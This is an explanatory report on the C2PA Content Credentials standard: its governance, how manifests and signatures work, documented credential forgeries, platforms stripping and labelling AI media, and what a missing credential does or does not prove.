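# C2PA and the Content Credentials standard for media provenance

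## What C2PA is and how a Content Credential is made

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that writes an open technical standard for recording where a digital file came from and what happened to it. The record usually sits inside the picture, video, sound file or document it describes, and it carries a digital signature so that later tampering can be detected. The public name for this record is a Content Credential, and the technical name is a manifest. Camera makers and news publishers use manifests to vouch for real recordings, and AI companies use them to mark media their models generated.

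Provenance is the history of a file, including what made it, when, and what people or programs have done to it since. A flawless provenance record does not show that content truthfully depicts real events, which is what most people mean by authenticity. The record can be flawless for a photograph of a 2015 flood that is posted in 2026 as last night's flood, or for an AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened. The coalition's name includes the word "authenticity", but version 2.3 of its technical specification (C2PA, 2026) defines the term much more narrowly, as a set of facts about the content that cryptography can show have not been tampered with.

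A credential also doesn't establish whether the history it contains is true. C2PA (2025), in a white paper on the standard, disclaims any judgement on that point and says that a check covers only whether the record is well formed and unaltered. If a signer writes something false, the signature is still valid. The record may also have gaps, because a program that ignores the standard can edit a file without updating the record. C2PA answers that a later signer can add a new manifest, and that people can then trust the file because they trust that signer. This relies on the signer's reputation and doesn't fill the gap in the record.

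### Where the standard came from and who runs it

Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 to let creators attach their name and an editing history to their work. The BBC and Microsoft worked with other news organisations on Project Origin, which was meant to let audiences confirm that a news clip came from the outlet whose logo it carried. C2PA (2025), in an introductory slide deck, still describes the two as complementary, with the CAI covering provenance and history for digital media in general and Project Origin providing a pipeline for certifying and tracking news. Both need a signed record that software can tie to a particular file, and in February 2021 their backers set up C2PA to write a single format. The PDF Association's *Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA)* page calls this a unification of the two efforts, but both continued, and under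 C2PA's charter they are partners that supply requirements.

Legally, C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit within the Linux Foundation that provides standards groups with a ready-made legal entity. The original membership agreement lists six steering members: Adobe, the chip designer Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes software for verifying photographs. Each steering member appoints one representative to the steering committee, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a three-quarters vote. General members can join every working group but have no seat on the committee. Contributors can join only the groups that the committee opens to them, and they have no part in decisions that need the three-quarters vote. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, anyone may implement the specification without joining or paying a licence fee.

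The committee has changed a good deal since 2021. According to C2PA's *Membership* page, it now has eleven members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Several of these companies decide whether users see a credential, and they now help to write the format. Arm, now a general member, had left the committee by May 2024, when C2PA (2024) announced that OpenAI had joined and listed the other members. Intel, now a contributor, still had a seat in September 2024, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). In July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok, the newest member, had moved up from general member. The same statement lists Clement Wolf as chair.

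Users mostly encounter the standard as a small "cr" icon, which C2PA introduced as its official mark. Under the terms in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), the foundation, rather than any member company, owns the icon and all of the project's other trademarks as a condition of hosting the project. C2PA uses them under licence.

C2PA also wants its specification to become an international standard, but progress has been slow. A committee of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has the text under the number 22144. According to *Authenticity of information*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, work began in October 2024 and a draft followed in January 2025. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* entry places that draft in the enquiry phase, when ISO's members vote and comment. The Association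 for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) voted no, although its comment, in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, says that the details are fine but someone should check the versions of the other standards that the draft cites. As of December 2026, ISO 22144 still appears to be a draft. A planned extension for PDF files builds on it, and comments on an early draft of that extension closed in August 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/CD 32008* entry.

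JPEG Trust, a related standard from the committee responsible for the JPEG image formats, reached ISO publication before Content Credentials. It is a broader framework that lets an organisation write its own rules for judging media from recorded facts. Part 1 came out in 2025, and a new edition entered the approval stage on 17 February 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC PRF 21617-1* entry. The two standards overlap enough that ISO gave the JPEG Trust draft an annex on its relationship to Content Credentials.

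### One picture, two manifests

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a harbour, opens the file in Photoshop with Content Credentials switched on, crops it and saves it. C2PA's rules specify most of what must happen at each step, and each company chooses which optional details to add.

OpenAI's software starts with the assertions, which are single statements about the file, each with a label and a small block of data. For a generated picture, the important assertion is the list of actions. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, this list contains the action `c2pa.created` with the digital source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A platform can look for this entry to label AI pictures automatically. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, maintains the vocabulary of source types, which also has values for camera captures and for composites that are partly AI-made. Other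 assertions may hold a thumbnail or ordinary metadata.

One further assertion ties the record to the file. C2PA calls it a hard binding, and for an ordinary image it is a cryptographic hash: a short number, computed from the file's bytes, that changes unpredictably when any of those bytes changes. With the common hash function SHA-256 the number is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the picture. The formula is

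h = SHA-256(all bytes of the file outside the exclusion range)

The exclusion range is the part of the file where the manifest will sit. Because the manifest contains the hash h, a hash over the whole file would need its own value as an input. The software therefore reserves a padded gap of fixed length, hashes everything before and after it, and then fills the gap. The assertion stores h along with the start and length of the gap, so anyone who repeats the calculation knows what to skip.

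Next comes the claim. This is mainly a list, with a pointer to each assertion and a hash of that assertion's contents, plus some details such as the name of the software. OpenAI signs the claim and nothing else:

signature = Sign(OpenAI's private key, claim)

Signing one short list protects every assertion on it, because an altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the list. The signature comes with a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who or what holds the key. C2PA keeps a trust list of such authorities, which issue certificates to products that have passed its conformance program. The core specification has no field for the name of the person who typed the prompt.

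Most manifests also have a signature from a time-stamping authority. The security researcher Buchanan (2026) explains in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that a remote server signs a statement that it saw a particular hash at a particular time, which proves that the signed data existed by then. The time-stamp also lets software establish, years later, that the certificate was valid when OpenAI signed.

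Assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, and OpenAI's software writes it into the gap. It adds some kilobytes to the file.

Photoshop cannot rewrite OpenAI's statements without invalidating OpenAI's manifest, so it writes a new manifest. (C2PA does let a later program delete certain assertions, such as a location, but the program must declare the deletion in its claim.) The new manifest's list of actions contains `c2pa.opened`, then `c2pa.cropped`. An ingredient assertion names the ChatGPT picture as the parent, points to OpenAI's manifest and stores the results of Photoshop's check of that manifest. A new hard binding covers the bytes of the cropped file, and Adobe's key signs a new claim. The saved file contains both manifests. Adobe's comes last, which makes it the active manifest, whose hash should match the current picture.

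However, nobody who has only the cropped file can recompute OpenAI's hash, because the pixels outside the crop are gone. OpenAI's signature over its claim still verifies, but the link between that claim and the cropped picture now depends on Photoshop's earlier check. C2PA acknowledges that without the ingredient's own data, a validator can confirm only that such a check took place.

A validator, the software that checks a manifest and reports the result, goes back over the same steps:

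1. It finds the active manifest and verifies Adobe's signature over the claim, using the public key in the certificate. It also looks for the authority behind the certificate on the trust list.
2. It checks the time-stamp, and whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
3. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
4. It follows the ingredient assertion to OpenAI's manifest and checks that too, as far as it can.
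5. It hashes the picture's bytes outside the exclusion range and compares the result with the stored h.

If everything agrees, the user can learn that the picture came from a generative model at OpenAI and that Photoshop cropped it.

If someone changes one pixel and leaves both manifests in place, the SHA-256 hash of the image data will differ from h in about half of its 256 bits. Adobe's signature still verifies because the claim is unchanged, but the image no longer matches its hard binding, so the validator reports a failure. A forger could write the new hash into the assertion, but then the assertion would no longer match the claim. If the forger also corrected the claim, the signature would fail, and making a new one requires Adobe's private key or another key that the validator accepts.

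The comparison only passes or fails. It cannot show which pixel changed or whether the change matters, so a retouched face and a routine recompression for the web produce the same failure. C2PA's statement that any modification breaks the link and signals tampering is too strong, because recompression is not tampering in the ordinary sense and bytes inside an exclusion range can change without affecting h. The signature protects the manifest's own bytes, but since version 2.2 C2PA has also let software exclude a file's traditional metadata, which is unprotected unless an assertion repeats it. A soft binding (a watermark or fingerprint) tolerates small changes better and can be used to find a lost manifest.

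### How the design changed

C2PA released version 1.0 in December 2021. Digital Watch's *Industry group launches specification for content provenance* described it at the time as a way for creators and editors to selectively disclose who had made or changed a piece of content and how. According to C2PA's version history, version 1.2 added the digital source type to actions in October 2022. This field can now mark AI output with the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`.

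Version 2.0, released in January 2024, was the sharpest break from earlier versions. C2PA stopped treating people and organisations as actors in the system, and introduced its trust list for certificates that belong to hardware and software. It also removed the assertions for endorsements and the assertion on the use of a work for training and data mining. Version 2.0 divided the claim's list of assertions into created assertions, which are the signer's own statements, and gathered assertions, which are material the software merely collected when it built the claim. The signature covers both lists, but the signer vouches only for the created assertions.

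Version 2.1 (September 2024) mainly addressed security, and C2PA states that it dealt with every publicly disclosed vulnerability. It required validators to check ingredients, and every standard manifest to say whether its file was newly created or opened from an existing one. It also distinguished between well-formed, valid and trusted manifests, with trust depending on the certificate as well as the cryptographic checks. Version 2.2 (May 2025) added a common way to look up manifests through soft bindings, and limited C2PA's trust list to certificates issued specifically for signing claims. Version 2.3 (December 2025) extended the format to live video and plain text, as C2PA (2026) announced the following February. Buchanan cited version 2.4 on 2 October 2026, and version 2.5 dates from the same month.

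Companies can build on c2pa-rs, an open-source Rust library that creates, signs and checks manifests. Adobe's engineers maintain it through the CAI, and other tools, such as the command-line program c2patool, use it. The library is optional, and the specification takes precedence where the two differ. In practice, though, a product that relies on the library implements the standard as the library does, including any bugs. Software can also lag behind the specification. C2PA introduced "regions of interest", which let an assertion point at one part of a picture, in April 2023; the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* (2024) for c2patool lists an update to support them under October 2024. C2PA lets a validator support just one version of the specification and skip anything it does not recognise, so two validators that both follow the rules can give different accounts of the same file.

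## What a valid credential proves, and how credentials have been forged

A validator can place a manifest at one of three levels. A manifest is well-formed if its structure follows the specification, valid if the signature and all the hashes also check out, and trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list. The c2pa-rs library, however, returns only "invalid", "valid" or "trusted", according to the documentation on docs.rs, so it has no separate result for a manifest that is well-formed but fails a cryptographic check.

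The difference between valid and trusted matters most to an ordinary viewer. Anyone can generate a key, make a certificate in the name of a famous newspaper and sign a manifest that passes every cryptographic check. A valid result therefore does not prove who the signer is.

### Who counts as trusted

C2PA's security guidance requires every validator to recognise the official trust list, but also lets operators add their own authorities. Two validators that follow the rules can therefore report the same picture differently, one as trusted and the other as merely valid.

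C2PA's conformance program is the route to a certificate from a listed authority. C2PA soft-launched it in June 2025 and then opened it to submissions from software developers, device makers and certificate authorities, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Products that sign media can reach one of two assurance levels. Level 1 is the baseline, and Level 2 requires evidence, rooted in the device's hardware, that the app and the system it runs on are genuine. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2.

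C2PA presents its certification program as a guarantee that products work together and meet its security requirements. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, dispute this in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). They found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Nobody examines the source code or tests how the product behaves, and the program sets no security requirements for validators.

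Before the official list existed, C2PA's public Verify website used an interim one. C2PA froze that list to new entries on 1 January 2026, but the certificates already on it can be used to sign until they expire. C2PA promises that anything signed with such a certificate while it was in force will always count as valid under the old rules. Some older credentials have nevertheless stopped working. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot by the Arizona Secretary of State that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in two common tools, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

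Most camera makers that sign pictures at capture are not in the program. As of 2026, some phone camera apps had passed it, but no dedicated camera had.

| Maker | Start of signing | Trust list for its certificates | In the conformance program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | October 2023 (M11-P) | C2PA's interim list | No |
| Sony | March 2024 (α1, α7S III) | Sony's own | No |
| Canon | July 2025 (EOS R1, R5 Mark II) | Canon's own | No |
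| Nikon | August 2025 (Z6III), suspended in September | None: Nikon revoked the certificates | No |
| Google | September 2025 (Pixel 10) | C2PA's official list | Yes, Level 2 |

A validator that uses only C2PA's lists may therefore report a genuine Canon photograph as valid but not trusted. Sony co-chairs C2PA but also runs its own scheme. Its free C2PA certificates can sign any file, so they don't by themselves show that a Sony camera took the picture. Showing that also requires a second, proprietary signature that only Sony's service can check.

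According to the IPTC, Truepic, one of C2PA's founders, was the certificate authority when the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada became the first participants in a scheme for news publishers in 2024. The IPTC later added a second authority, GlobalSign.

### From a trusted credential to a real scene

Suppose a viewer reasons that a photo has a trusted camera credential, so it shows a real scene. This takes four premises:

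1. Nobody has changed the file or its record since signing.
2. The signing key is still good.
3. The device signs only what its sensor recorded.
4. The sensor saw what the viewer supposes.

A forger needs only one of them to fail, and there are documented failures of all four.

### Changes to the file or its record

The first premise mostly holds for the pixels of an honestly signed photo. Golaszewski and colleagues found no weakness in the underlying cryptography, and retouching another person's signed picture still breaks the hard binding, but dates and places are less secure.

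The full technical study by Golaszewski and colleagues includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to search for ways an attacker could subvert it. The team found that the signer and the validator can end up with different times for the same signature. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. The team did this to a picture, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning. An honest time-stamping authority will certify only the current time, so the swap can only make a picture look more recently signed than it was. Someone could still use it to pass off a picture of an old flood as one from last night. The team suggests putting time-stamped assertions inside the signed data.

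In October 2026, Buchanan produced a picture of a lottery ticket that showed the winning numbers and had a genuine time-stamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan had signed a real photograph of a ticket with an exclusion range that covered the whole file, so the hard binding protected nothing, and then edited the numbers in after the draw. None of the verification tools Buchanan could find flagged it. A validator could easily reject a file that is excluded in full, but partial exclusions are harder to handle because some formats need them. A PNG file, for example, contains checksums that change when software inserts the manifest. Buchanan proposes that the specification list the permitted exclusions for each format and that validators enforce the list.

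Location data can sometimes be altered without detection even when the signer is honest. Google's Pixel 10 Pro places a photo's GPS position in the exclusion range, which the signature doesn't cover. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one such photo, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA allows such exclusions for privacy, so that people can remove a location after taking the picture. The researchers accept that C2PA claims to detect changes only outside the exclusion range, but they list protection of the whole file as an additional goal that any provenance system should meet. A viewer who sees a map position next to a "valid" result is unlikely to know that the position is unsigned.

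Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.5 appeared on 9 October 2026, after their study and a week after Buchanan's post.

### Whether the signing key is still good

If an unauthorized person gets hold of a key, or a device turns out to sign things it shouldn't, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate. This protects viewers only if validators check whether it has been revoked.

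A forged credential can pass validation even after its certificate is revoked if the software doesn't check for revocation, as happened with Nikon in 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the Z6III and used it to get a credential onto an AI-generated picture. Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the camera, and that the credentials on their existing photos no longer counted as proof of provenance. Horshack's forgery continued to pass validation. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available tools contained code to check for revocation but did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, the forged pictures correctly failed.

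Golaszewski and colleagues say the camera's certificate was revoked in November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's Inspect tool, a conforming validator, still reported the signature on the AI picture as valid. A second conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid but didn't show the revocation either.

C2PA made these checks optional out of concern for privacy. It permits only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator queries a server about one certificate. The server's operator can then learn that someone at a given internet address is examining a file signed with that certificate. If each photo has its own certificate, the query identifies a single photo. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that C2PA forbids a more private alternative, a revocation list, which a validator can download whole and search on the user's machine. Their argument seems right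 about privacy, and it undercuts the main reason for leaving the check optional. Such lists can grow large, but that is not the objection the team reports from C2PA. A signer can also store the certificate's status in the manifest at the time of signing. This would not expose a flaw like Nikon's, because the certificate had not been revoked when Horshack used it.

### Whether the device signs only what its sensor recorded

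Nikon added signing to the Z6III in firmware released on 27 August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture that it should not have signed. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several raw frames into one image. The camera signed the result without checking that every frame came from its own sensor, so an outside frame could get a credential. Horshack, who tested the flaw, first used a frame from a camera without C2PA support, and within weeks had a signed digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

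The camera signed data it should not have accepted, but it used its key as designed and no key leaked. Nikon suspended the service, although cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. Horshack said Nikon had done all it could. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that in-camera signing was still unavailable in early 2026.

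An update can in principle fix a mistake like Nikon's. The problem Buchanan demonstrated on Pixel phones in August 2026 is more serious, because it affects the only design in the table above that had reached Level 2. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe that design for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. The phone creates its signing keys inside a separate security chip, the Titan M2, which strongly resists attempts to extract them. Before Google issues a certificate, its servers check hardware evidence that the phone is genuine, that it started up with approved and recently patched software, and that the request comes from the real camera app. Lynch and Hanna concede that all of this depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

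Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, attacked that dependency. The hardware evidence describes how the phone started, so if an attacker exploits a bug to take full control afterwards, the evidence still looks clean and Google's servers issue certificates as usual. The key stays in the chip, but the attacker doesn't need to extract it, because the chip signs whatever the operating system sends and cannot distinguish sensor data from an AI-generated file. Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a credential for an unedited Pixel Camera photograph, and a YouTube video that carried the platform's "captured with a camera" notice even though it wasn't.

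Google removed the notice from the video on the day of the post, and Buchanan linked to another forgery. Google classed the underlying report as "Won't fix (infeasible)", on the grounds that a real fix would require redesigning the operating system's software. Patches close individual bugs, but Buchanan notes that a public exploit already worked on fully updated Pixels at the time, that governments and phone-forensics companies keep private ones, and that cheap hardware attacks don't depend on the patch level. However, a Samsung update did stop an early version of the hardware attack.

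Revocation would be a poor remedy even if every validator checked for it. Google gives each photo its own key and certificate to keep photos from being linked to one another. Revoking the certificate of a known forgery would therefore not affect any other forgery from the same phone, and Google deliberately doesn't keep the records that would connect them.

AI companies can protect their signing keys more easily than camera makers can. Users of ChatGPT and similar tools are online, so the company can sign the file on its own servers, according to the software engineer Goedecke. Programs that work offline may need a local key, which someone could try to extract and misuse. Cameras have the same problem, and the person using the camera may be the one who wants to deceive. Most people have not broken into their own phones, so a Pixel credential is still decent evidence for an ordinary snapshot.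 It is weaker evidence for a picture that could swing an election or a lawsuit, because the effort of forging it would be small compared with the reward.

### Whether the sensor saw what the viewer supposes

Even a perfect camera can photograph actors, a model village or a screen. Horshack and Buchanan needed technical skill, but photographing a good monitor with a signing camera takes little, and the credential correctly records that the camera took a photograph.

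Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth information from the moment of capture to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat display. As of December 2026, it works only for still images, and photographers pay $24.99 a year for the signing licence. A staged scene also has depth, so it can pass this check. Sony states that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true.

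C2PA says its standard does not establish whether content is true, which is a fair reply to critics who fault it for failing to detect staged photos. The disclaimer is a weaker defence of the standard's promoters, because Golaszewski and colleagues found that their public statements and promotional material, including an Adobe video, have at times overstated what the technology can do.

An honest signer can also be wrong. In March 2024 BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, began attaching Content Credentials to some news pictures and videos. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes the aim as building the team's checks into the published media. One of the videos showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti. A correction dated 28 March in BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify* says that a social media user had misleadingly added some of the gunfire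 on the soundtrack from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that passage and changed its commentary.

The error was the BBC's failure to notice that a video it had received was doctored, not a fault in the cryptography. A signature could only show that the BBC stood behind its own check, so users could not detect the error from the credential. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* reports that people surveyed in the BBC's trial responded very positively to the extra information, which is evidence that audiences like to see such checks, but not that the checks are correct.

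### Publishers that sign their own output

Credentials can support a more modest inference, that the BBC published a file carrying its trusted signature. This holds if the file is unchanged and the BBC's key has not been compromised, regardless of what any sensor recorded. The BBC can keep that key on its own systems, away from people who want to forge its reports. Whether to believe the report then depends on whether the viewer trusts the BBC. The Haiti video would correctly pass this test, since the BBC did publish it.

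The IPTC's Origin Verified News Publishers List uses certificates to confirm which organisation signed, not to assess its editorial position. Germany's WDR and Deutsche Welle joined after the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, followed by Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and Ireland's RTÉ. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, began signing in July 2026 with a certificate under C2PA's official list.

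In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a report on a media provenance conference in Tokyo, the journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) sees a reversal in how broadcasters think about the standard. They once hoped that signatures would help expose fakes, but AI video is now so hard to tell from real footage that the task has become how to sign what is genuine. Kodera also reports that broadcasters are far from having an unbroken record from the camera to the viewer. Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support only in 2025, and apart from Adobe Premiere, editing tools do not support the format, not even those made for news. A publisher that signs the finished report can do without most of that record, but viewers must then trust its newsroom for everything that happened before signing.

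On 6 October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that the British government would also spend some weeks testing credentials on its own digital content, so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers can confirm that an item really came from government. The announcement directs them to Adobe's Inspect, the validator that had still reported Horshack's forgery as valid months after Nikon revoked the certificate. If a department lost control of its key, people who relied on Inspect might get no warning.

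## What a missing credential means: stripping, watermarks and platform labels

AI companies and social media platforms have promised to tell people when a picture or video is AI-made. For Content Credentials to do this, the generator must attach one, the file must keep it, the platform must read it, the platform must then display a notice, and the viewer must understand that notice. If each of these five steps worked four times out of five, independently of the others, viewers would see and understand a notice on only about a third of AI-made files, and some of the steps fail more often than one time in five.

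### Which generators attach a credential

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began attaching manifests to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and later to the output of its newer image generator and of Sora, a video app it has since discontinued. Its images now also carry SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Runway, the video editor CapCut and Adobe attach manifests too. Adobe's assistant keeps them when it crops or resizes a picture, according to *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio*. Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung attach them to images from their own AI tools. The French company Mistral joined on 2 December 2026. According to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is on by default in Mistral's own app, but developers who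 use its models must opt in.

Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found no Content Credentials on images and videos from Meta AI. IPTC explains that Meta AI instead writes the standard source-type value for AI output into ordinary photo metadata. The field is unsigned, so anyone can change or delete it. A test six months later still found the field but no manifest. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* that Meta attach both Content Credentials and invisible watermarks. According to the Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta replied that it is exploring stronger credentials.

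Some generators add only a visible logo, and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave out every mark. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect malicious content from such models to carry no disclosure. The people most determined to deceive can choose their generator, so their content tends to lack a credential from the start.

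### How a file loses its manifest

Software that doesn't support the standard isn't designed to copy a file's manifest. When someone uploads a photo, the platform typically decodes it into pixels, shrinks it and compresses it into a new file. The new file has no manifest unless the platform adds one. Copying the old manifest isn't enough, because its hard binding wouldn't match the new file, so the platform would have to sign a new one, as Photoshop did for the cropped harbour picture. A screenshot loses more, because the device makes a new picture of whatever is on the screen and never opens the original file.

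Cloudflare, which stores and resizes images for many websites, offers site owners a setting that preserves an image's existing manifest during resizing and adds a signed record of the change. The setting cannot restore a manifest that an earlier program dropped, and it has no effect on screenshots.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a credential issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. YouTube labeled the clip "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

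A platform can read a manifest before stripping it, so it can still label the file. But stripping prevents users from checking the manifest themselves, and if someone downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read.

### What platforms read and show

Indicator had run a larger test of labelling in the autumn of 2025, using 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

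Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC traces many of the remaining failures to mismatched formats. Instagram appeared to check the ordinary metadata field and ignore manifests. LinkedIn checked manifests and ignored the field, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both but could interpret only OpenAI's manifests, which are simpler than Google's and follow a different version of the specification.

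The most detailed audit so far is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026), which used ten popular AI tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI origin. Using an empty account, the team posted all 17 files to three platforms and the eight videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

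| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Uploads labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two audits used different tools and the second was small, so the columns don't measure a trend precisely, but Instagram's change is too large to be a sampling accident. It labelled every file from Gemini, Grok and OpenAI in September, which suggests it now reads manifests. Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labelled. TikTok missed both OpenAI files although their manifests were intact, and YouTube missed the OpenAI video. But YouTube labelled a Luma video that had only a visible logo, so it must use something besides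 metadata. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which signals had survived. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools use were generally still detectable. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as metadata and as a Content Credential. YouTube did so for some files.

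Uploads from a cooperative researcher are an easy test because nobody has tried to remove the marks. To see what ordinary users encounter, the team collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms and examined 500 of them by hand. They searched mostly for risky subjects, such as war, disasters and politicians, and partly for AI terms. Following the EU's definition, they counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically imitated a genuine recording and could mislead a viewer. Of the 43 deepfakes they found among the posts on risky subjects, 14 (33%) had a platform label. The team required clear visual evidence of generation or manipulation, so the 43 exclude any deepfakes they could not recognise. The deepfakes in the whole sample, including those found through AI terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

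Even an existing label can be hard to find. In the full collection, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, while the rest appeared only in the post's description. Many labels also depend on the honesty of creators, who had added 42% of those on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. Meta tightened its rules on 2 December 2026. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Instagram and Facebook now require labels on realistic AI images, video and audio, and limit the reach of unlabelled posts that they detect. This gives honest creators a stronger reason to disclose, but Meta still has to detect unlabelled AI posts from everyone else.

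### What viewers make of a label

In a 2025 experiment, Gamage and colleagues showed each of 911 people social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. Labels made participants more likely to believe that the content was AI-made, but did not significantly change their willingness to like, comment on or share it. How much participants trusted the label depended on its design.

In a 2026 paper, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used focus groups and a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU to study how labels on AI images affect belief. Participants treated the label, which described how an image was made, as evidence of whether the accompanying claim was true. They judged false claims less credible when the accompanying AI image had a label, but they also became less inclined to believe true claims illustrated with a labelled AI image. When labels were in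 use, false claims accompanied by real photographs gained credibility, apparently because people took the lack of a label as a good sign.

This side effect matters more when labelling is patchy. A platform that labels a third of deepfakes informs the viewers of that third, but it may also make the other two-thirds more convincing.

### How much a missing credential proves

Simple arithmetic shows that two conclusions people draw are weak at present: that a photo without a camera credential is probably fake, and that a photo without an AI label is probably real.

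Let c be the share of genuine photos that carry a credential, and assume that no fakes do. (Forged credentials exist, but a few of them would barely change the result.) A genuine photo lacks a credential with probability 1 − c, and a fake always lacks one. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds that the photo is fake by

1 / (1 − c)

If 10% of genuine photos and no fakes carry a credential, a missing credential raises the odds that a photo is fake by a factor of only 1.1. If 90% of genuine photos carry one, the odds rise by a factor of 10. Suppose that 20 of every 100 photos are fake. At the 10% rate, 72 genuine photos and all 20 fakes lack a credential, so a photo without one has a 22% chance of being fake. At the 90% rate, only 8 genuine photos lack one, and the chance is 71%. All of these rates are hypothetical.

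How much a missing credential means depends on the share of credentials that survive until someone views the photo. If 90% of cameras signed their photos but platforms stripped 95% of the manifests, only 4.5% of genuine photos would still have one, and the factor would fall to 1.05. A missing credential on a social media feed would then mean almost nothing, however many cameras supported the standard.

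The rate c must also fit the photo in question. A witness to police violence may have an old phone that cannot sign photos. In that case, c is zero for the witness's pictures, and a missing credential is no evidence against them, even if most other photos have one. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as credentials spread, and warn that this could discredit genuine recordings of human rights abuses.

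A missing AI label, by contrast, makes a photo less likely to be fake. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and never label a genuine photo by mistake, the absence of a label multiplies the odds of a fake by about two-thirds. In the same collection, a missing label lowers the chance that a photo is fake from 20% to about 14%, which is far too small a drop to justify concluding that the photo is real.

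OpenAI applies the same caution to its public checking tool. When the tool finds no signal, OpenAI lists possible reasons other than the picture being a photograph: it may have been made before marking began, someone may have stripped the metadata, or edits may have degraded the watermark.

### Watermarks that lead back to the record

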